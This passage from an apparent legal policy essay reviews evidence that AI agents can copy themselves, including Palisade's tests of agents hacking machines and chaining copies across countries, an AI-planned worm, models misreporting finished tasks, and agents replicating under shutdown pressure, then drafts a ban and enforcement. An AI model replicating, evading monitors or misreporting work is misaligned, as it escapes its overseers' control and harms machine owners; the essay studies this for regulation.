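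Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can pierce the veil if owners have mixed the company's money with their own, used the company to hide a fraud or given it too little capital. An owner who orders wrongdoing or carelessly creates a harmful system is also liable. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps.

The supplier shouldn't rely on that. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York case, a man was accused of splitting his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued him personally. The state's highest court held that the companies' low assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make him liable. It would be far easier to split a fleet of agents among companies this way.

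An owner can also empty a company after it has started trading. When discussing whether owners would let agents keep their earnings, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. Existing law lets creditors reverse some such transfers, but the supplier would have to prove its case and find the money.

### Whether minimum capital is enough

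Requiring companies to hold capital would help, but the amount needed depends on what the capital is for. In the invented case, a company with just over $100,000 to lose would pay for the check. It would need $200,000 to cover the supplier's whole loss, and $6 million if the same fault hit 30 suppliers in one afternoon.

A fixed minimum for capital would be too high for an agent that sorts files and too low for one that makes large payments. Delaware's draft partly avoids this problem by also requiring enough capital for the company's business. But that amount is hard to estimate for a new kind of agent, and a list of the company's liabilities won't normally include future mistakes. The cash requirement at least makes it harder for an owner to fund the company with assets that turn out to be worthless.

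Holding capital is also an expensive way to cover rare losses. If the shop could earn 5 percentage points more by investing elsewhere, keeping $200,000 in cash would cost it $10,000 a year. A careful shop could get the same protection for a premium of $2,000 plus the insurer's costs. But an insurance policy wouldn't count towards the minimum cash under Delaware's definition.

A better rule would let owners keep limited liability only while the company had insurance that increased with the value of its transactions. Owners would be personally liable for any shortfall in the required cover. The retailer could still put its agent in a separate company, but it would have to pay for the risk through the premium. The rule would depend on insurers selling policies that cover purely financial losses and ordinary mistakes by agents, but several insurers have sought to exclude AI from their policies.

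## Judging whether AI agents can copy themselves

An insurer can cover the shop's purchasing agent because the shop applies for a policy, but nobody would apply for one to cover a copy that the agent had set up on a stranger's server. How urgently lawmakers need to deal with such copies depends partly on whether today's agents can make them. Test results on this have changed a lot since early 2025.

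### What an agent would have to do

To replicate, an agent has to obtain a machine and the model weights, start a working copy, and keep it running. It could rent a machine, which takes money and sometimes proof of identity, or break into one. An agent running on an open-weight model can download the weights. The weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT stay on servers that the developer controls, so the agent would have to steal them. Keeping the copy running means paying the rent or avoiding discovery, perhaps for months.

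Researchers often test for less than this. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as creating a separate running copy, with the same functions, on a device the system already "has access to". For self-replication, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to copy its weights, code and supporting software to other machines without human supervision. A copy that ran for only five minutes would meet either definition.

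Agents may also have an easier way to copy themselves, which tests of weight-copying miss. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define an agent such as OpenClaw. Such an agent could copy those files to another machine and keep using a model that a company hosts. The company could cut off the copy once it identified the account, so this kind of copy seems less dangerous than one with its own weights.

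### Testing the steps separately

An agent that cannot do one of the necessary steps probably cannot replicate. Failing a test of a single step is therefore good evidence that an agent is still safe, but passing such tests is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. An agent that managed each of four independent steps 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into 20 types of task. These include signing up for a cloud account, getting model weights past security measures, and passing an identity check with false documents. The institute tested seven leading models in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types, and on the hardest versions of 9.

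Those scores are easy to misread, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded in only 7% of independent attempts would score just over 50%. But some scores may be too low, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights or to set up lasting copies. The institute expected better image generators to improve results on the identity check. It concluded that no model could yet do everything replication requires, and added that passing every task would not prove a model could replicate.

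Success on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the institute's trends report of December 2025, cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered only some of the capabilities an agent needs to replicate, so a 60% score does not mean that a model would replicate itself in 60% of attempts.

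### Copying onto a machine within reach

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested all but the hardest parts of the process in March 2025. They gave each of 32 AI systems ten attempts to set up a working copy of itself on a device it could already reach. They mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched them off.

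Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The smallest had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. As models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10% to 70%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested more capable models on separate steps and found little risk. Pan and colleagues say the companies published too little about the software around their models for others to reproduce the tests. Pan and colleagues' own software prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and explain what it still lacked, which may have helped.

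An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treats the Fudan study and *RepliBench* as conflicting, rating the first as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the second as weak evidence that they can't. They conflict less than this suggests, because *RepliBench* tested, among other things, whether models could earn money, pass an identity check and hide, none of which the Fudan systems had to do. Both results could be right if models in early 2025 could install a copy on an available machine but could rarely obtain and keep a machine themselves. The review's rating rests on these two studies, and more demanding tests have appeared since.

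### Palisade's test of the whole process

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, added the break-in. They gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a second machine and install a copy of a model there with the software that lets it act. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered a request. The main results, published in May 2026, leave out attempts in which the model refused:

| Model | What it copied | Refused | Tried | Made a working copy |
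|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 6 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 4 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 42 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 46 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 77 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
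| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 11 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The best result rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Results from a single step can mislead. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 attempts, so it would have scored 100% on a test of hacking alone. But it copied the weights in only eight attempts and produced two working copies. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and started the copied model in 26 of 37 attempts, but only six copies responded. Most of the later improvement came in the steps after the break-in.

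Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it raises the rates. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. These lower rates are only limited reassurance, because Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and often complied when the request was worded differently. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse.

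Copies could make further copies. In the main series, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first prompt. The researchers stopped the chain there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

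Palisade measured its success rates under easier conditions than an agent would probably face on the real internet. It built the target machines to be vulnerable, each with one simple weakness, login details within reach and none of the defences a business would normally have. It also told the agent where the target was, and made sure the target had enough storage and the specialised chips (GPUs) that large models need. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle.

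The closed models also copied a Qwen model rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% result therefore isn't self-replication in the strict sense, and it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could escape from Anthropic's servers. The best rate for an agent copying its own model was 33%. But the distinction would not help a business that found an unknown AI system running on its server.

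### Results since June 2026

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time without intervening. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

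Many of those copies contained only the agent software, not a model, because their machines lacked a suitable chip. They sent prompts to a model on an infected machine that had one. The researchers had designed the worm to spread and built common weaknesses into the network. The study is therefore strong evidence that a skilled person could build such a worm, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary business agent could become one by accident.

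In October, Anthropic researchers asked whether a copy needs a powerful machine. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also joined 15 Android television boxes, at about $55 each, to run a model with 26 billion parameters. It produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so a page of text would take more than 20 minutes.

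They then tested the whole process on eight simulated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事*. As in Palisade's tests of closed models, GLM-5.2 installed a different model rather than copying itself. The devices also had no password on the connection it used. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers therefore call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

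Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If such models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight ones, but the forecast is specific enough for others to check soon. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* concludes from the same study that broad autonomous spread is not imminent.

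A network of television boxes would also have little computing power for its size. According to the study's figures, as reported by 华尔街见闻, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 high-end data-centre chips. The copies would run slowly, but shutting down one building would not stop them.

### Would ordinary defences notice?

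The best reason for doubt is that these tests mostly lacked the defences of real networks. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and a sudden transfer of that size, followed by heavy use of expensive chips, could alert a business that monitors its machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the worm was tested on a deliberately vulnerable network. It argues that familiar measures, such as dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing known weaknesses, would still interrupt the worm's spread. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) likewise considers the threat less novel than it seems.

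Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect such copying in principle, but argue that companies working with AI routinely move large models, and that each copy in their tests was set up differently, which makes a common pattern harder to find. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They compare this with a 2024 estimate by Mandiant, a security company, that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

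The comparison may understate how well defences work, because a 119-gigabyte transfer is much more conspicuous than many intruders are. But if defenders were slow, copies could multiply even at a low success rate. A copy that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt took as long as a successful one, this would take about 8 to 17 hours. The copy would also need to find badly protected machines with suitable chips, and Air and colleagues say that few servers on the internet have such chips.

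An agent that rents its machines doesn't need to break into them, but it has to pay. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes payment and identity checks as important barriers. It also cites Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, where the machines and software are already in place. His point matters because tests on poorly protected outside servers are weak evidence about a company's internal systems.

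OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in also suggest that a company can detect strange behaviour without understanding it. Defences will probably stop many copies, but it would be unwise to assume they will stop nearly all of them as models keep improving.

### Whether an agent would try

In the Palisade tests and the worm experiment, people told the agents to spread. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025, according to Air and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and their task put them under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent is running, to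 see whether the agent copies itself in response.

An agent might therefore copy itself because copying helps with its task, even if it has no lasting goal of surviving. If the shop told its purchasing agent to stay available at all times, putting a spare copy on another server would be an obvious way to comply.

No public report appears to confirm that an AI agent outside a test has copied itself, including its model, and kept running beyond its owner's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on dozens of its servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, but that is different from installing a working model there. Albeu reports that engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off. When several American companies had computer failures in November 2026, investigators found causes such as a router installation and a software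 bug, though a cabinet secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible.

The lack of a confirmed case is only partly reassuring. A copy that hid well would not appear in the record, and investigators might mistake one they found for ordinary malware.

### How urgent this makes a ban

Several AI models can copy themselves once they have a suitable machine, and some can also break into a poorly protected one, so lawmakers can no longer assume that models lack this ability. The remaining obstacles are mostly outside the model: the security of other people's computers, cloud companies' identity checks and the scarcity of suitable chips. Nobody has shown an agent overcoming all of these by itself, so the evidence doesn't justify treating self-replication as an emergency already under way.

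The evidence justifies starting on a law now. Palisade's best result went from 6% to 81% in less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill, and the newest models in that study date from March 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines in 6 to 12 months. His forecast goes well beyond what any of these tests has shown. But even a much milder attack would be harmful, and a law passed afterwards could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

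Voluntary rules have also become looser. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards in 2026, and that OpenAI had already moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. A legislature that relies on the companies to warn it of the danger should at least ask them to keep testing for replication and publish the results.

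The first serious case will probably involve a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent, because that requires only a capable model, not one that decides to escape. Lawmakers can therefore act without first settling whether AI systems want to survive. There would be stronger evidence that agents can copy themselves if one did so on a defended network where it had to find its own targets, or if a copy stayed online for weeks and paid for its own servers. Either result would be a good reason to speed up legislation.

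## Writing a ban on unauthorised self-replication

A ban has to stop unauthorised copying without stopping the routine copying that keeps a website running. Several groups have proposed wordings since 2024, most of them a single sentence long. The differences between them would matter a great deal in court.

### Four proposals

The earliest of these proposals came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, would ban any AI "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A red line is a limit that an AI system must never cross. This one also applies to an AI that creates new systems as capable as itself. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross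 it.

In March 2025 members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published *AI red lines*, which lists possible red lines for AI behaviour. One of them is a ban on copying: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The council members stressed that they were not recommending any item as law. They thought a good red line should be clear, universal and obviously unacceptable to cross. A flat ban on copying fails the last test, because few people would object to a company's agent starting a second copy with the company's permission.

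The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025 and urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people had signed the call when it launched, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two nonprofits, CeSIA (2025) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

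The call doesn't mention self-replication. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, offers one example of a red line: a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". But the campaign endorses no particular red line, so a signature is not evidence of support for this one. The Chinese company Z.ai signed the call. In Anthropic's test, Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model across simulated Android devices. The ban in the website's example might have prevented Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2.

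The Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Under the declaration, AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate", with no exception for copying that a human has approved. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so many of them may assume such an exception.

### What has come of the proposals

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and met diplomats from more than 20 countries. They hoped that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution on red lines, or that a group of willing states would open treaty negotiations.

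Political interest grew in September 2026. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. But the United States told the Security Council that it opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, favoured a summit on AI but said there was no time to prepare one for that month's meeting (Business Standard, *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, 2026).

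On 24 September the organisers of the Global Call (CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group) issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), clarify liability and create an authority with enforcement powers. They put recursive self-improvement ahead of self-replication, which the statement doesn't mention, although its signatories say that their list is not exhaustive.

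Three months before their own deadline, they were also still asking governments to open negotiations. An international agreement by the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely, so a ban on self-replication will probably have to start in national law.

### Bills, enacted laws and company policies

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to join a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The bill mentions self-replication only once, where it would give the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan that analyses, among other things, the "self-replication capabilities" found in testing. It wouldn't forbid replication, though an agent that copied itself against instructions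 would meet the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, probably many times what any developer has used for a model of that size. The testing requirement would therefore almost certainly not cover Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* makes the general point that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold.

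Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention self-replication. The bill would create a federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the summary gives subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. A later release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely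 to pass Congress.

A House bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), comes closer in one respect, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes the unauthorised removal of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model. This definition would cover a closed model that copied itself off its developer's servers, but not an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

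No enacted law appears to forbid self-replication by name. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions it as a risk of general-purpose models, but the Act's list of banned practices does not include it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, surveys prohibitions in Europe, several American states and China on practices such as social scoring, deepfakes and the manipulation of children. It describes none of them as covering replication.

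The Global Call's website argues that developers' own safety frameworks already put red lines into practice, but this is much less true of replication than of hacking. If a model reaches OpenAI's critical level for hacking, the company's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now has a comparable rule for replication.

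Limits on hacking don't cover an agent that copies itself to a machine it rents. The companies could reply that the limits still cover the worst kind of copying, since that usually requires an agent to break into a machine it doesn't own. However, companies can also rewrite these policies whenever they like.

### Banning the act or the capability

A ban could cover the act of self-replication, which would penalise somebody after an agent had copied itself, or the capability, which would stop people from building or releasing an agent able to do so. The World Economic Forum's rule covers the act, while the IDAIS statement and the Global Call's example cover the capability.

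The main argument for banning the capability is that the damage may be permanent. The article on the OECD's site argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. If copies of the shop's purchasing agent are running on 40 unknown servers, fining the shop will not stop them.

Copying a model takes no special ability. An agent has to download files, install software, rent a server and fix whatever goes wrong, which is what businesses pay coding agents to do. Even some models small enough to run on a personal computer can do it, so a literal ban on models that can copy themselves would apply to models that people have already downloaded.

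Developers would also struggle to prove that a model lacks the ability. If a model fails to copy itself in *n* independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 straight failures, and a 1% rate over a million similar tasks could still mean 10,000 copies. Such a test would also understate the risk, because people deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and a random sample of attempts would miss most of them. According to the article on the OECD's site, developers of today's language models "probably cannot" give the proof it calls for.

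The word "designed" in the Pro-Human AI Declaration would narrow the ban. Someone who built a self-copying worm would clearly violate it, but the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it trained the model to write software and that the model's ability to copy itself was a by-product.

It is better to ban unauthorised self-replication for everyone and place extra duties on developers whose models are capable of self-replication. A developer whose model copied itself in realistic tests would have to restrict what the model could do, report the results and protect its weights more carefully. The duty to test should apply before anyone releases an open-weight model, and it should depend on what a model can do, not only on how much computing went into training it.

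### What counts as a copy

If the definition covered only an identical model running with identical software, an agent could evade it by compressing the weights or changing a line of its instructions. The IDAIS wording avoids this by including new systems of similar or greater ability, but it also covers an agent that helps engineers train a better model, which is a different activity with different risks.

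Two other kinds of copying could fall outside the ban. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model in Palisade's tests, the target machine ended up with an unauthorised agent but no copy of Claude. And if the ban counts only copies that include the model, it doesn't cover an agent such as OpenClaw copying only its text files.

A law could instead define a copy by what it can do. Any AI system that an agent starts would count if it could carry on the agent's work without the original. That would include compressed models, substitute models and a copied set of text files. It would exclude a backup that nobody has started, and a simple chatbot that a coding agent installs on a customer's website. Regulators would still have to decide how much of the work the new system must be able to do. But other proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI that seeks power, are much harder to define. The article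 on the OECD's site suggests that this is because self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

### Who can authorise a copy

IDAIS and the Global Call's website both make an exception for human approval, but neither specifies whose approval counts. A criminal who tells an agent to spread across other people's computers has given explicit approval. Read literally, both exceptions could allow the deliberate release of a self-copying agent.

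To authorise a copy, both whoever controls the machine, such as the business that owns or rents it, and a legal person who will be responsible for the copy need to agree. A software licence shouldn't be enough, because the licences of open-weight models generally let anyone make copies.

The ban must state that the agreement has to come from a person or an organisation, not from the agent. American law already lets an "electronic agent" make binding contracts for the business that uses it, so without this rule the shop's purchasing agent could rent a server in the shop's name, accept the terms and so authorise its own copy.

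The ban should let people approve copies in advance. IDAIS requires human "assistance" as well as approval, which seems to mean that somebody must help with each copy. A company with a busy website might start 200 copies of an agent in an afternoon and shut them down at night, and an engineer who had to help with each one would do so without checking it. An advance limit, such as 200 copies on the company's own account for no more than 24 hours, would give more protection. Vague instructions shouldn't count as approval, so an employee who tells the purchasing agent to "stay available at all times" has not approved a spare copy.

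### Whom the ban would bind

Any ban on an AI system's behaviour is a rule that people must follow. The World Economic Forum's article spreads responsibility over developers, deployers and users, which leaves unclear whom a prosecutor should charge. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill puts its duties on developers, including anyone who substantially modifies a large model. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would add criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

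The penalty should depend on what each person knew and controlled:

- Someone who orders an agent to copy itself onto machines without permission should face criminal charges. So should someone who learns that their agent is doing this and lets it continue.
- A deployer should pay a civil penalty if it failed to take reasonable precautions, for instance by giving an agent a payment card and no limit on renting servers. It would also have to compensate anyone the copy harmed.
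- A vendor should be liable if its product lets agents copy themselves by default or hides such copying from the customer.
- A developer should be liable for skipping the required tests or concealing the results, but not for every copy that a stranger makes of a model it released lawfully.

Under these rules, the employee who typed "stay available at all times" would not be a criminal, because she neither wanted a copy nor knew of one, though the shop might still have to pay.

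A short version of the ban might read: "No one may cause an AI agent to start another AI agent, or fail to take reasonable care to prevent it from doing so, unless the person who controls the machine it would run on has agreed and an identified legal person has accepted responsibility for the new agent." The law would define "another AI agent" as one able to continue the first agent's work, and would let people agree in advance within stated limits.

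### Five test cases

The article on the OECD's site recommends marking out what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. The table applies this method to the four published wordings and the short version above. Where a wording bans a capability, whether an agent breaches it depends on what the agent could do, so the table assumes that the agent could act only in the way described.

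| Case | IDAIS | World Economic Forum | Global Call website's example | Future of Life Institute | Short version above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service adds copies of an agent under load | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed within limits set in advance |
| An agent starts sub-agents on the same model | Forbidden unless a human approves and helps | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed if a human authorised it | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed within the deployer's limits |
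| A user asks an agent to install itself on a second computer | Allowed if the user also helps | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed if whoever controls the computer agrees and somebody accepts responsibility |
| An agent trains a successor | Forbidden unless a human approves and helps | Not covered | Allowed if a human authorised it | Forbidden if the agent does it autonomously | Not covered until the agent sets the successor running |
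| An agent copies itself to a stranger's machine | Forbidden unless some human approves and helps | Forbidden if the agent acts alone | Forbidden unless some human authorised it | Forbidden | Forbidden, whoever ordered it |

The cloud service is the easiest case because ordinary scaling software usually starts the copies, and the AI agent has no part in the decision. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is unclear here only because someone could argue that the whole service is an AI system designed to multiply.

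Sub-agents are a better test of whether a wording is practical. The shop's purchasing agent may start a sub-agent that runs on the same model with different instructions. A literal reader could call that a copy. If so, three of the published wordings would disrupt a very common way of building agents.

The owner's agreement matters for the user's second computer. If it's her own laptop, nobody else has a reason to object, but if it belongs to her employer, her request shouldn't be enough. Under the Global Call's example, it would be. The World Economic Forum's rule is unclear here. Her request suggests that the agent isn't acting "autonomously", but the article defines forbidden behaviour as something an AI must not do even to satisfy a human request.

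The short version deliberately leaves most successor training to other laws. A developer might use an agent to train a new model on the developer's own machines, with management's approval. Any danger then comes from the new model's capabilities, as it would if humans had trained it. AI Safety Connect proposes limits on recursive self-improvement for this case. A ban on replication should apply only if the agent sets its successor running without permission.

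### Whether computer-crime law is enough

Breaking into a stranger's machine is already a crime, which is a good argument against a new law for cases where somebody deliberately releases a self-copying agent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself to thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he had meant his program to enter computers without permission. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against someone who told an AI agent to spread.

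The argument is much weaker when nobody told the agent to copy itself. Morris wrote his program to break into other computers, whereas the shop's employee only wanted the purchasing agent to stay available. A penalty for failing to take reasonable precautions would cover such cases without treating careless people as hackers.

An agent may also copy itself without breaking into any system, by renting a server with money it earned online and following the provider's rules. Computer-crime law is of little use here because the agent had permission to use the server. The proposed ban would still apply because no legal person had accepted responsibility for the copy.

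Congress could instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would be simpler than passing a separate statute. An amendment might cover careless deployers, but an anti-hacking law is a strange place for a rule about agents that rent servers without hacking or fraud.

### Whether the ban would reach ordinary models

Critics also fear that capability bans would outlaw useful products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. This worry is understandable, because the official summary's definition includes AI that can "easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later release refers more narrowly to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains.

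The objection is stronger for replication. People can argue about whether a model matches human intelligence, but some models that run on personal computers can already copy themselves. Enforcing a ban on that ability would punish people who had never let an agent copy anything.

Supporters of a capability ban reply that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers find convenient. The article on the OECD's site compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. They argue that if a single escaped copy could cause a catastrophe, it would be reckless to wait until an agent replicates before intervening.

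A regulator can keep a nuclear reactor from starting, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Current agents also need poorly protected machines and scarce chips to spread, so one stray copy is unlikely to be catastrophic. The nuclear comparison better fits future models that could break into well-defended networks, find their own machines and keep copies running for months. A legislature could require developers to get a licence before releasing a model with all of those abilities, and for other models ban only the act of unauthorised self-replication.

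## Enforcing a ban and dealing with ownerless agents

People can enforce a ban on unauthorised self-replication only by controlling something a copy needs. A copy needs model weights, a machine, a network connection and, if it rents the machine, money. Developers, cloud companies, payment firms, internet providers and police each control some of these, but none of them can stop every copy.

### Developers

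The developer of a closed model can keep the weights on its own servers, restrict which employees can access them, and cap how much data leaves the machines that store them. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the cap is 5 gigabytes a day. An agent or a thief would need 200 days to send out the whole model, which gives security staff plenty of time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025.

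A developer can also test whether a model replicates before releasing it, and close any account through which a copy uses a hosted model.

These measures depend on the developer recognising trouble on its own systems, which OpenAI was slow to do before the Hugging Face break-in. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers regularly publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, which could report how often agents tried to escape and how many employees have access to model weights. Companies already hold most of this information, so the cards should be cheap to produce. But a company whose agents often tried to escape would be tempted to leave that figure out, so lawmakers should probably make it compulsory, even if only regulators see it.

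### Companies that rent out computing power

A cloud company can switch off a copy on its machines without knowing who owns it. If the company checked its customer's identity, it can also tell investigators who rented the machine. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson calls computing power the clearest place to start requiring credentials, because no agent can run without it. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise require agents to provide more information before renting AI chips.

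In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The companies would also have to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as not enacted.

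The proposal would help only a little with replication. It doesn't require identity checks on American customers, so it would not cover a server that the shop's agent rented in the shop's name. The reporting duty applies to training, so it would not cover an agent that installs an existing model. Suitable machines are also cheap enough to rent without standing out. A rule aimed at replication would have to cover domestic customers and fairly small rentals, which would burden many students and small businesses.

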